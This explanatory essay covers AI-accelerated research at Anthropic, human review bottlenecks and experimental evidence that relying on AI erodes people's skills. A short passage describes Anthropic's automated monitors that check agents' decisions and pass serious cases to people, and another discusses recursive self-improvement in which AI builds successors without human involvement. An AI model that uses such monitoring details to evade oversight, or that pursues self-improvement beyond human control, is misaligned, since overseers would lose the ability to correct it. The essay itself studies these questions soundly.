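### Whether research has sped up

If AI is replacing scarce human inputs, research should speed up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether research there had sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central finding that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not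 cause it.

The estimate depends on which models METR includes. It is 1.4 when the data cover all developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news post that is weaker evidence than METR's own report. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later rise look steeper. The index covers well-specified tasks, where a test can score the answer, so it does not measure whether machines have become equally good at choosing problems.

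Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet progress only doubled, which is odd if they are right. Weak links could explain the gap. If AI made a little over half of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. But the estimate came from informal polls and interviews, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them. New ideas may also have become harder to find, or the work may have had to wait for computing power.

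A shortage of computing power would slow research no matter how skilled the researchers were. Bottlenecks like this don't depend on human competence, so they are no reason to expect enfeeblement to slow technology.

METR did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This is some evidence against a hard ceiling, but outsiders cannot examine it closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He also says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make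 the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Technological progress is coming to need less human input, but how much further this has to go is less clear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people, less than a year away. Contrary to the weak-links argument, such an extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

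### Where people still hold up the work

As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, review by human engineers has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Anthropic describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If writing a program takes four days and reviewing it takes one, making the writing instant would speed up the whole process at most fivefold.

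Counts of output can hide such a delay. The Next Web reports 275 million commits, or saved changes to code, a week on the hosting platform GitHub by mid-2026. A commit counts whether or not anyone uses the program. Counting scientific papers has the same weakness, since ten thousand more would barely advance science if nobody could tell which were right.

A company can relieve the bottleneck by training more reviewers, reviewing less, or letting machines review. Anthropic already relies heavily on machines to monitor its agents. An automated system checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Engineers also supervise agents in their daily work, but people could not read everything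 at this volume.

Handing review to machines would speed up research and make it less dependent on human skill. It would also remove one of engineers' main reasons to keep that skill, and much of the practice that teaches it to beginners. Progress continues without the engineers if the machines can judge code as well as they could. But if the machines miss a kind of error that an experienced engineer would have caught, the company may find out only after it has few such engineers left.

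## What experiments show about human skill when AI does the task

A fall in human skill was an assumption in the formulas for research effort. Experiments can test whether people get worse at a task when they hand it to AI, by giving them an AI tool, then taking it away and measuring what they can do without it.

Using AI may leave people worse at a task in three ways. They may lose a skill they have because they stop using it. They may never learn the skill because AI does the exercises that would have taught them. Or they may give up sooner when a task gets hard, and so achieve less without AI even if they have forgotten nothing. A refresher course might help a surgeon who is out of practice, but it would do little for one who no longer tries.

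### Practice and decay

A rough equation shows how these processes fit together:

change in skill per year = g × P × (100 − S) − d × S

Here S is a person's unaided skill at one task, from 0 to 100. P is the amount of practice, with 1 meaning that the person does all the work. g measures how much a person learns from practice, and d measures how quickly skill fades without it. The factor (100 − S) slows learning near the top of the scale. If practice stays constant, skill settles at 100 × gP / (gP + d). The equation is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data on AI users.

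Delegation mainly lowers P, the amount of practice. It can also raise or lower g, the gain from practice, because a learner who copies an answer gets little from the problem, while one who asks why the answer is right may learn more than by struggling alone. The decay rate d probably stays the same, but there is less practice to offset it. Lower persistence also reduces P, because people who give up easily practise less even without AI.

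If g is 0.45 and d is 0.05, an expert who does all the work stays at 90. The table gives skill levels after five years for people who keep all, a fifth or none of their practice.

| Practice kept | Expert who starts at 90 | Beginner who starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 83 |
| One-fifth | 77 | 32 |
| None | 70 | 0 |

An expert who delegates four-fifths of the work loses 13 points of skill, while a beginner who does the same ends up 51 points below the level they would otherwise have reached. These numbers are invented, but in this equation the beginner loses more for any values of g and d, because the expert loses skill only as fast as it fades and the beginner misses everything the delegated practice would have taught. The equation also ignores that people usually relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it, which further favours the expert.

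### Experienced doctors before and after AI

Concern about skill decay has traditionally focused on pilots who rarely fly by hand, but the most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

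Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors kept doing many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the centres introduced AI.

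The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

Whether the AI caused the drop is much less certain, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the drop about the same size. Workload is a bigger problem, because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022. The centres therefore took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

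Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below the rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened. A heavier workload or a change in the patients would also explain the figures, since either could lower detection with and without AI.

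The drop was also too fast for forgetting to be a likely cause. The number of unaided examinations fell by less than a fifth, so the doctors still got plenty of practice. At the decay rate used above, even three months without practice would lower an expert's 90 by only about one point. If the AI was responsible, it more likely changed how hard the doctors looked. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this explanation and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. Attention might recover faster than a forgotten skill, but their study did not test this.

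Other evidence on colonoscopy is more encouraging. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls results from Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal" about doctors who use such software. For now, the Polish study justifies running a proper trial, but it is weak evidence that AI makes experienced doctors lose their skills.

### Learners who practise with AI

Trials with learners can establish causes better, because researchers can randomly assign who gets the AI. The largest of the well-known trials, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly a thousand pupils. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

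One group of pupils practised without AI, a second used a tool that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used a tutor version of the same model, GPT-4, with instructions to protect learning by giving hints. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary tool and 127% higher with the tutor version than without AI. In a later exam taken without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary tool scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI.

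The tutor version largely removed this harm but didn't raise test scores. The Hechinger Report notes that pupils who had practised alone did just as well on the test. The tutored pupils had more than doubled their practice scores, yet they apparently learned no more than the pupils without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice sheets could not have known this. The pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*.

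The trial covered one school, one subject and a few lessons, and it used GPT-4, which is now an old model. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but that might not help. Bastani and colleagues say the pupils used the tool as a "crutch", and a more reliable tool would be even more tempting to depend on.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 working programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

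The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27, a gap of about 15%. But Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%, and Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

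The gap was widest on debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin offer the plausible explanation that the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. The debugging gap matters for the review bottleneck at AI companies because human reviewers of machine-written code have to find errors.

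The trial was small, lasted about an hour, and tested people immediately afterward. The programmers earned a flat fee for finishing quickly and had no job that depended on knowing Trio, so they may have tried less hard to learn than a new employee would. On the other hand, they used a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents, which write and run programs with far less human involvement, to leave people with even less understanding. Telling people to practice without AI may also not be enough to make them do it. In an early pilot, about a quarter of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings.

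### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured persistence by giving people a "skip" button. The paper reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers, and the others had no assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

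People who had used AI solved 57% of these final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the result has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people in the AI group could have the assistant solve those problems for them. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so more people with weak arithmetic remained among the AI users.

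The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions beforehand. Among the 585 people left in the analysis, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group solved 77%. The gap was still significant, but about a third the size of the original. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%. Both differences were significant.

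The evidence for worse performance is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for lower persistence is mixed. Most adults learned fractions years ago, and the control group had just spent ten minutes remembering how they work, a warm-up the AI group missed. In terms of the equation, this short loss of practice might explain much of the gap in performance, even if AI didn't damage anyone's ability or change their willingness to try.

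Liu and colleagues propose a more worrying mechanism. If a machine finishes a task in seconds, people may come to expect that speed, so working without it feels slower and more tiring. They then delegate more, which raises their expectations further. People who rarely work alone would also never discover what they are capable of. This loop could matter a great deal over years, but the experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards. Participants also received the same pay whether they answered correctly or skipped, so the skip rates show how people behave when little is at stake, and someone repairing a water supply would have more reason to persist.

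### People who learned from the machine

In other trials, people knew more after using AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half were allowed to use AI. Everyone then took a test without it.

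Students without access to AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and access raised the score by 6.7 percentage points. On a new test a week later, the advantage was still 5.1 points. That week, the students who had been allowed AI also wrote clearer and more relevant essays without help, although the estimate for overall quality was too imprecise to be sure it had improved.

One likely reason AI helped at Middlebury but hurt in the Turkish school is that the two trials measured different things. The Turkish pupils could have the AI solve problems, and the exam tested problem-solving. The Middlebury students could have the AI write the essay, but their test asked about the subject. Those who had AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, which was the work the test rewarded.

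Their total study time hardly changed, probably because there was little else to do in the laboratory. In the equation, the trial shows that AI can increase g while P stays roughly constant. Outside the laboratory, many students use AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes accept that this could reverse the result, and they do not claim that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. Students in the AI group also broke the rules more often on the first test, which may explain up to a third of the immediate gain. The participants attended a selective college, and the gains were smallest among those with the lowest grades and admission scores.

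The result is not an outlier, though. Contractor and Reyes collected 22 other estimates from 13 randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 57th percentile. Losses often came from tools that could do the exercises for the learner, and gains from tools set up as coaches. For example, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial with 274 people in which those who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17% in mathematics, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. This comparison makes the hints look a little better than they are, since almost any decent help should work better than none.

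Results in programming are also mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2023 experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which learners who had used AI did better a week later on a test of modifying code.

Workplaces also offer some contrary evidence. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The assistant raised the number of problems they resolved by about 15% on average, according to Shen and Tamkin's review of earlier work. When the system went down, the workers kept at least part of what they had learned from it. Outages are a useful test because they remove the AI during real work. But this job may be unusually good for learning. The same questions recur and workers see a good reply each time, whereas a programmer who never opens the generated code can't learn from it this way.

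A third possible result is that people neither gain nor lose skill. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of consultants without technical training who could do data analysis with AI but not once it was taken away. The study compares the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants had lost no skill, because they could not do the analysis before either. But if their firm had stopped hiring trained analysts while the consultants had AI, it would have lost some of its ability to do the analysis without AI.

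### Differences by style of use

People in the same trial with the same tool end up with very different amounts of skill. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted most of them into six groups.

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
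| Repeatedly had the AI check or fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The twelve people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, close to the 67% Techzine reports for programmers without AI. People who used AI but kept thinking seem to have learned about as much as those who worked without it. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, which suggests that understanding the code matters more than typing it.

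Liu and colleagues found a similar split in their second experiment. The 61% of AI users who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. At Middlebury, students who had the AI do the work wrote much better essays while they had it. A week later the advantage was gone, but they did no worse than students who never had AI.

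The people who asked for hints chose to use the AI that way, and their choice may reflect differences that were already there, so their results don't show that anyone can avoid the harm by asking for hints. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, about 12% of the AI group said they never used the assistant, which means they did the same thing as the control group. Yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with the control group's 77%. The AI could hardly have helped people who ignored it, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though they had not scored significantly better on the short pretest. The same could be true of people who ask for hints.

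The Turkish trial is better evidence on this point because Bastani and colleagues assigned pupils to either the tutor or the ordinary tool. It shows that a tool's design can prevent most of the harm, but not that people would choose the safer tool if both were available. A student with homework due in an hour has an obvious reason to choose the ordinary one.

### Longer studies, and the step to whole populations

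If short-term losses accumulate, longer studies should find larger losses. The evidence on this is limited. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis of university studies, found no significant link between the length of a study and the effect of AI. This is slight evidence against accumulation, but the studies differ in many other ways, so comparing them could easily miss a real effect.

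Some studies of real courses suggest that using AI can harm learning. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised students' homework scores but lowered their exam results. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually quickly and did unusually well on it, which suggests that they had AI do it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 randomized trial by André Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning* as part of growing evidence that students are skipping the mental work that leads to learning. That working paper was released in June 2026 and had not yet been peer reviewed.

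School records cannot easily show how AI use affects skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that students score much higher on assignments for which AI is available than in supervised exams without it. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the paper does not attribute the gap to AI. More generally, it notes that trials measure what people have learned but include few people, while records of AI use cover millions of people but do not measure their skill.

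There is good evidence that people can learn less about a particular task, or do it less well alone, after AI has done it for them. The effects appear within minutes to months and depend heavily on whether the person still does the part of the task being tested. There is weaker evidence that experts lose skill, and hardly any on how long losses last once people go back to working unaided. None of these studies shows that a whole population has become less competent. Showing that would require surveys of the same skills over many years, and evidence that the losses outweighed whatever people learned in the time they saved.

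The studies also provide little evidence about upper-tail skill, on which the technological frontier depends most. Their participants were mostly pupils, undergraduates, people recruited online and programmers using an unfamiliar tool. The Polish doctors were experts, but they had already mastered the procedure being studied. No study has yet followed a group of young researchers or engineers from their first AI-assisted job until they are old enough to have to replace their teachers. According to the equation above, beginners like these have the most to lose.

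## How rising output can hide falling skill

Employers, schools and governments rarely test what people can do without AI. They count the errors a team fixed, the marks a class earned on its homework, or the value of what a country sold. If people used AI along the way, these figures measure assisted performance, not unaided competence. Assisted performance can be higher even when unaided competence is lower, as with the Turkish pupils who did better at practice and worse in the exam.

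### A better total from a worse inspector

Suppose an inspector checks welded pipes for faults with the help of software. She catches a share h of the faults and the software catches a share a, independently, so that knowing what one missed tells you nothing about what the other missed. A fault gets through only if both miss it, and together they catch:

1 − (1 − h) × (1 − a)

At first she catches 80% of the faults and the software catches 50%. Only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% get past both, so together they catch 90%. Ten years later she catches only 60%, but the software catches 90%. Now 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% get past both, so together they catch 96%, and the pipes are safer even though she misses twice as many faults as before.

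The joint rate also doesn't show how much skill she has left. If she had lost all of it, the software alone would catch 90%, the same as the pair caught at the start, and a manager who watched only the total would conclude that nothing had changed. With the total at 96%, the manager would also see little reason to retrain her, since restoring her old skill would raise it only to 98%.

The assumption of independence is optimistic, because an inspector who trusts the software may stop looking at the pipes it passes. If c is the share she catches of the faults that the software missed, the joint rate is a + (1 − a) × c. Under independence, c equals h and the joint rate is 96%. If she examines only half of the pipes that the software passes, c drops to 0.3 and the joint rate to 93%. If she examines none of them, the joint rate is 90%, the same as for the software alone.

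The inspector may also add nothing even when she examines every pipe, if the cracks that the software misses are too faint for her to see. An ordinary test could still find that she catches 60% of faults, but the software would catch all of those too.

Deference wipes out the gain in this example, but with worse software it would cause a loss. If the software caught only 70% of faults and she deferred to it completely, the share caught would fall from 90% to 70%. Even then, the firm might not notice, because it knows how many faults it caught but learns about the ones it missed only if someone finds them later.

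### When more assistance lowers skill, and when it also lowers output

The inspector example assumed a loss of skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) instead derives the loss from people's choices about how hard to work. In the simplest version of its model, a worker's output depends on the sum of effort, skill and AI assistance. Additional input brings diminishing returns, while each unit of effort is equally burdensome, so the worker aims for a certain sum and stops there. A better AI supplies more of that sum, so the worker puts in less effort. As long as skill stays fixed, improving the AI never lowers output.

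Skill can also change in the model. Workers move up through skill levels faster when they make more effort, and they fall back at a constant rate. Because better AI reduces effort, it also moves workers towards the lowest skill levels in the long run.

In an invented example, beginners have a skill of 0, experts have a skill of 10, and workers aim for a sum of 10. Output equals the sum up to 10, and each unit beyond that adds half a unit of output. Each year, a beginner has a 2% chance of becoming an expert, plus 2 percentage points for each unit of effort, and an expert has a 10% chance of becoming a beginner again. The table gives the long-run result.

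| AI assistance | Beginner's effort | Share of experts | Beginner's output | Expert's output | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 69% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 55% | 10 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 17% | 10 | 15 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 0 | 17% | 12.5 | 17.5 | 13.3 |

When assistance rises from 5 to 10, experts produce more and beginners produce the same amount, but average output falls because there are many more beginners. Aouad and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the population as a whole. At 15, the AI is good enough to raise output above all earlier levels. Someone who compared only the top and bottom rows would see output rise by a third and miss the loss of three-quarters of the experts.

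Output falls only if better AI reduces learning by a larger proportion than it raises what skill adds to output, and if skills fade fast enough. If experts in the example had a 0.2% chance of slipping back each year instead of 10%, 91% of workers would still be experts at an assistance level of 10, and average output would never fall as the AI improved. Aouad and colleagues therefore consider the paradox unlikely for basic skills that people hardly forget, and more likely for advanced or newly learned ones.

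The result depends mainly on the assumption that people learn through effort and that AI reduces effort. If learning did not depend on effort, better AI would always raise output. The model leaves out cases like the Middlebury students, who learned more with AI in about the same study time. It also assumes that workers ignore how today's choices affect their future skill, but this matters less, because output can still fall when they plan ahead. These proofs show that better AI can lower output, but not how often it does.

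Aouad and colleagues find that output can also fall without any loss of skill, if the AI sometimes fails and workers have to decide how hard to work before they know whether it has. Suppose a finished job is worth 1, doing it by hand takes effort the worker counts as a loss of 0.3, and the AI does either the whole job or none of it. If the AI fails 35% of the time, doing the job by hand as a backup is worth the effort, so every job gets done. If it fails only 20% of the time, the backup is no longer worth the effort, so a fifth of the jobs fail even though the AI is more reliable. The worker is deferring to the machine, as the inspector did, and her choice is sensible from her own point of view.

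### A threshold in the capacity to adapt

A different model concerns an ability that people hardly use in familiar work, so its loss could be even harder to see. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, calls it adaptive capacity, which roughly means being able to diagnose unfamiliar problems and move to new methods. People maintain it by exploring, that is, by working out for themselves what is wrong and trying alternatives. It changes as follows:

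change in capacity = η × E × z^γ × (1 − z) − ρ × (1 − E) × z

Here z is capacity and E is exploration, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term is the capacity people build by exploring, at a rate set by η. The second is the capacity they lose when they work by routine, at a rate set by ρ. The exponent γ is above 1, so a group with plenty of capacity gains more from the same exploration, for example because it still has mentors. AI use, A, reduces exploration according to E = E₀ − αA, where E₀ is exploration without AI.

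Battu illustrates the model with η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2, E₀ = 0.85 and α = 0.6. Without AI, a capable group settles at a capacity of 0.95. With AI use at 0.5, it settles at 0.71. At 0.6, losses exceed gains at every positive level of capacity, so capacity drifts towards zero. The threshold for this collapse is about 0.58, so raising AI use from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces capacity far more than raising it from 0 to 0.5.

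Removing the AI may not bring capacity back. In this example, a group without AI recovers only if it still has a capacity of at least about 0.05, because below that it loses capacity faster than exploring rebuilds it. The group would have to lose 95% of its capacity before it was stuck. If it only cut its AI use to 0.5, it would need a capacity of 0.29 to recover. Battu chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so they don't show how much AI a real society could use safely.

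Current output is a poor guide to resilience in this model because capacity matters mainly when conditions change. The rate at which a group leaves an outdated method is roughly proportional to e^(−b/z), where z is the group's capacity and b measures how hard the switch is. If capacity halves from 0.9 to 0.45, the rate falls to about a third of its earlier value for an easy switch (b = 1) and to less than a 250th for a harder one (b = 5). The group may still be working as efficiently as ever with the old method.

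The results depend on γ being above 1 and α being above 0. If γ were below 1, capacity would recover smoothly and would not collapse. Nobody has measured γ for any real organization. If α is negative, AI leads people to explore more, which raises capacity. A system that asks for the user's own diagnosis before answering might have this effect, so the sign of α may differ between two products built on the same AI model.

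### What national statistics count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period, and labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Neither depends on whether a person or a machine did the work. If an accounting firm prepares the same accounts in half the hours, its productivity doubles, whether its accountants have become twice as good or rely on software to do work they can no longer do themselves.

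Letting skills decline can even raise productivity for a while. If a senior engineer who spends five hours a week teaching juniors switches those hours to paid work, her firm's output rises at once, but years later it has too few good engineers. National accounts allow for the depreciation of machines but not of skills. Some productivity statistics adjust for workers' education and experience, but they count a degree the same whether or not its holder could still do the job alone.

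Aouad and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Tommaso Bondi and Gentry Johnson, which argues that standard methods overstate AI's net effect on productivity when workers' skills decline. Suppose a worker produced 10 units a day before she had AI, and after two years of using it produces 12 with it and 8 without it. A firm that compares her current output with and without AI will report a gain of 50%, but her output has risen only 20% since before she had AI.

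### Surveys of whole populations

Surveys that test people directly come closer to measuring what they can do unaided. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of mostly rich countries, runs the Survey of Adult Skills. Adults aged 16 to 65 solve reading and number problems while an interviewer supervises. The latest round took place in 2022 and 2023. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed over the past decade* compares the results with those of an earlier round, usually 11 years before, for the 27 countries and economies that took part in both. Literacy rose in 2, held steady in 14 and fell in 11. Numeracy rose in 8, held steady in 12 and fell in 7. Finland gained 15 points in literacy, while Korea lost 23 and Lithuania 28.

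AI chatbots can hardly have caused these falls, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Adjusting for changes in the population's mix of ages, sexes and immigrant backgrounds makes only a modest difference in most countries, but it reduces Austria's fall in literacy from 11.9 points to 5.6, which could be chance. The test also changed. It included more digital texts, and everyone took it on a tablet, whereas about a quarter of people had taken the earlier one on paper. The OECD allows for some of this uncertainty in its estimates.

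The average also hides opposite trends in most countries, where literacy declined among the lowest-scoring tenth of adults and improved among the top tenth (OECD, 2024). So the survey gives little sign that the most able readers were losing ground. But literacy fell among university-educated adults in 13 countries and rose only in Finland. This may partly reflect growing university attendance, which may have lowered the average graduate's ability.

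PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, is more relevant to AI because its latest round was in 2025. Since 2015, the average score in OECD member countries has fallen by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics, both to record lows (OECD, 2026). The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts the fall in reading since 2022 at about 14 points, so roughly half of the reading decline came in the three years when chatbots spread.

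Despite that timing, AI does not explain the fall in mathematics scores well. The OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) gives a drop of 15 points between 2018 and 2022 and a further 9 by 2025, so the decline slowed slightly, from 3.75 points a year to 3, after chatbots arrived. Science scores did not change between 2022 and 2025. Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026), from a federation of teachers' unions, does list excessive AI use as one cause of the decline, alongside shorter attention spans and the shortage of teachers.

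Students who said they did not use AI to draft text for assignments scored higher than those who said they did. But struggling students may be the most likely to let AI write for them, so this does not show that AI lowered anyone's score. Among frequent users who used AI to help them learn, those who had been taught to assess its information tended to do better than those who had not. These groups may also have differed to begin with, so this does not show that the teaching raised scores.

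Whatever caused it, the fall in reading matters for people's ability to supervise machines. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports a steep decline in the ability to evaluate information, which people need to check an AI's answer. However, general tests like these two surveys would not detect a loss of skill among the most skilled people.

### Testing people without the machine

To catch a widespread decline, Critch and Krueger propose that societies monitor attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health, using measures that people can broadly agree on. The OECD's surveys already cover literacy and numeracy. It would be wise to start measuring the rest soon, because once nearly everyone uses AI, it will be too late to collect earlier scores for comparison. Critch and Krueger also point out that much of the research on how media technology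 affects people is observational. A long series of test scores would be too, so it could reveal a decline but not explain it.

Employers could test the skills their work depends on. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) suggests measuring workers' skill with "holdout" tasks, which they do without AI. It also suggests using drops in unaided performance after periods of heavy reliance on AI to estimate how fast skill erodes. An employer should choose the holdout tasks at random, because managers may otherwise pick easy ones.

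The inspector's employer could measure both c and h by planting known faults, including some that the software misses. About 80 planted faults at each date would usually be enough to detect a fall from 80% to 60%, but detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100 at each date. A slow decline would therefore be hardest to measure in small teams of specialists, whose skills may matter most.

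Battu would add unfamiliar problems, since routine ones are a poor test of adaptive capacity. He also proposes an experiment in which teams reach the same level of AI use, some after long exposure and others after little, and then do a new kind of task without AI. If only current use matters, the teams should do about equally well. If the teams with long exposure do worse, and retraining closes the gap, that would support the idea that AI use runs down a stock of capacity.

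Testing doctors without AI can put patients at risk, because a doctor may miss a tumour that the AI would have caught. Using old scans or simulators avoids this risk, but doctors may try harder when they know they are being tested, so the results may overstate their usual skill.

### "The tool will always be there"

On one view, if people will always have a tool, assisted performance is the right standard and a fall in unaided skill does no harm. Accountants, for example, no longer practise long division, and people who need glasses wear them for their driving test.

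The objection is a good one when a tool is reliable and its mistakes are easy to spot. It is weaker for AI. The tool might fail or disappear, and even if people never lose access to it, how well they do with it can depend on what they know without it. In the fullest version of Aouad and colleagues' model, more skilled workers are better at telling when the AI has failed. With the AI that fails on a fifth of jobs, a worker who can always spot the failures will do those jobs by hand and finish everything, while one who cannot tell will finish only 80%. The skilled worker also gets regular practice on the jobs the AI cannot do, and the other gets none, so a population can split into a skilled group and an unskilled one.

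This reply gets weaker as machines improve. If the AI fails on one job in a hundred, the gap between the two workers shrinks to one percentage point. That hardly matters for writing product descriptions, but it matters a great deal for checking the welds on a reactor. Battu argues that the capacity to explore has an option value, meaning that it is worth keeping in case today's best method stops being the best, and this reply does not depend on the AI making mistakes. The option's value depends on how often the best method changes and on whether machines could find the new one by themselves.

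In both replies, people's ability to judge and adapt matters more than their ability to do every task by hand. An accountant loses little by forgetting long division, but still needs to notice when a total is ten times too large in order to check the software. Tests of unaided skill should therefore focus on whether people can recognize a wrong answer and work out what to do about it.

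## Slower growth when beginners lose access to the best experts

Much of the ability to spot a wrong answer is tacit knowledge. A junior auditor can learn the rules from a textbook, but she learns which totals to question by preparing accounts for a senior auditor and seeing what he sends back. If software prepares the accounts, the senior auditor keeps his skill and the firm produces more, but the junior may not learn this. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026), the economist Enrique Ide models how this could affect growth over several generations. In his model, the damage to growth depends less on how many beginners have jobs than on whom they work for.

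### How skill passes from experts to beginners

Everyone in the model works for two periods, first as a beginner and then as an expert. Beginners are all alike, while experts differ in skill. Each project needs an expert's judgment and N units of routine tasks. Machines do I of these units and beginners do the rest, one unit each, so the expert hires N − I beginners. Each beginner later becomes an expert with the same skill as the person she worked for.

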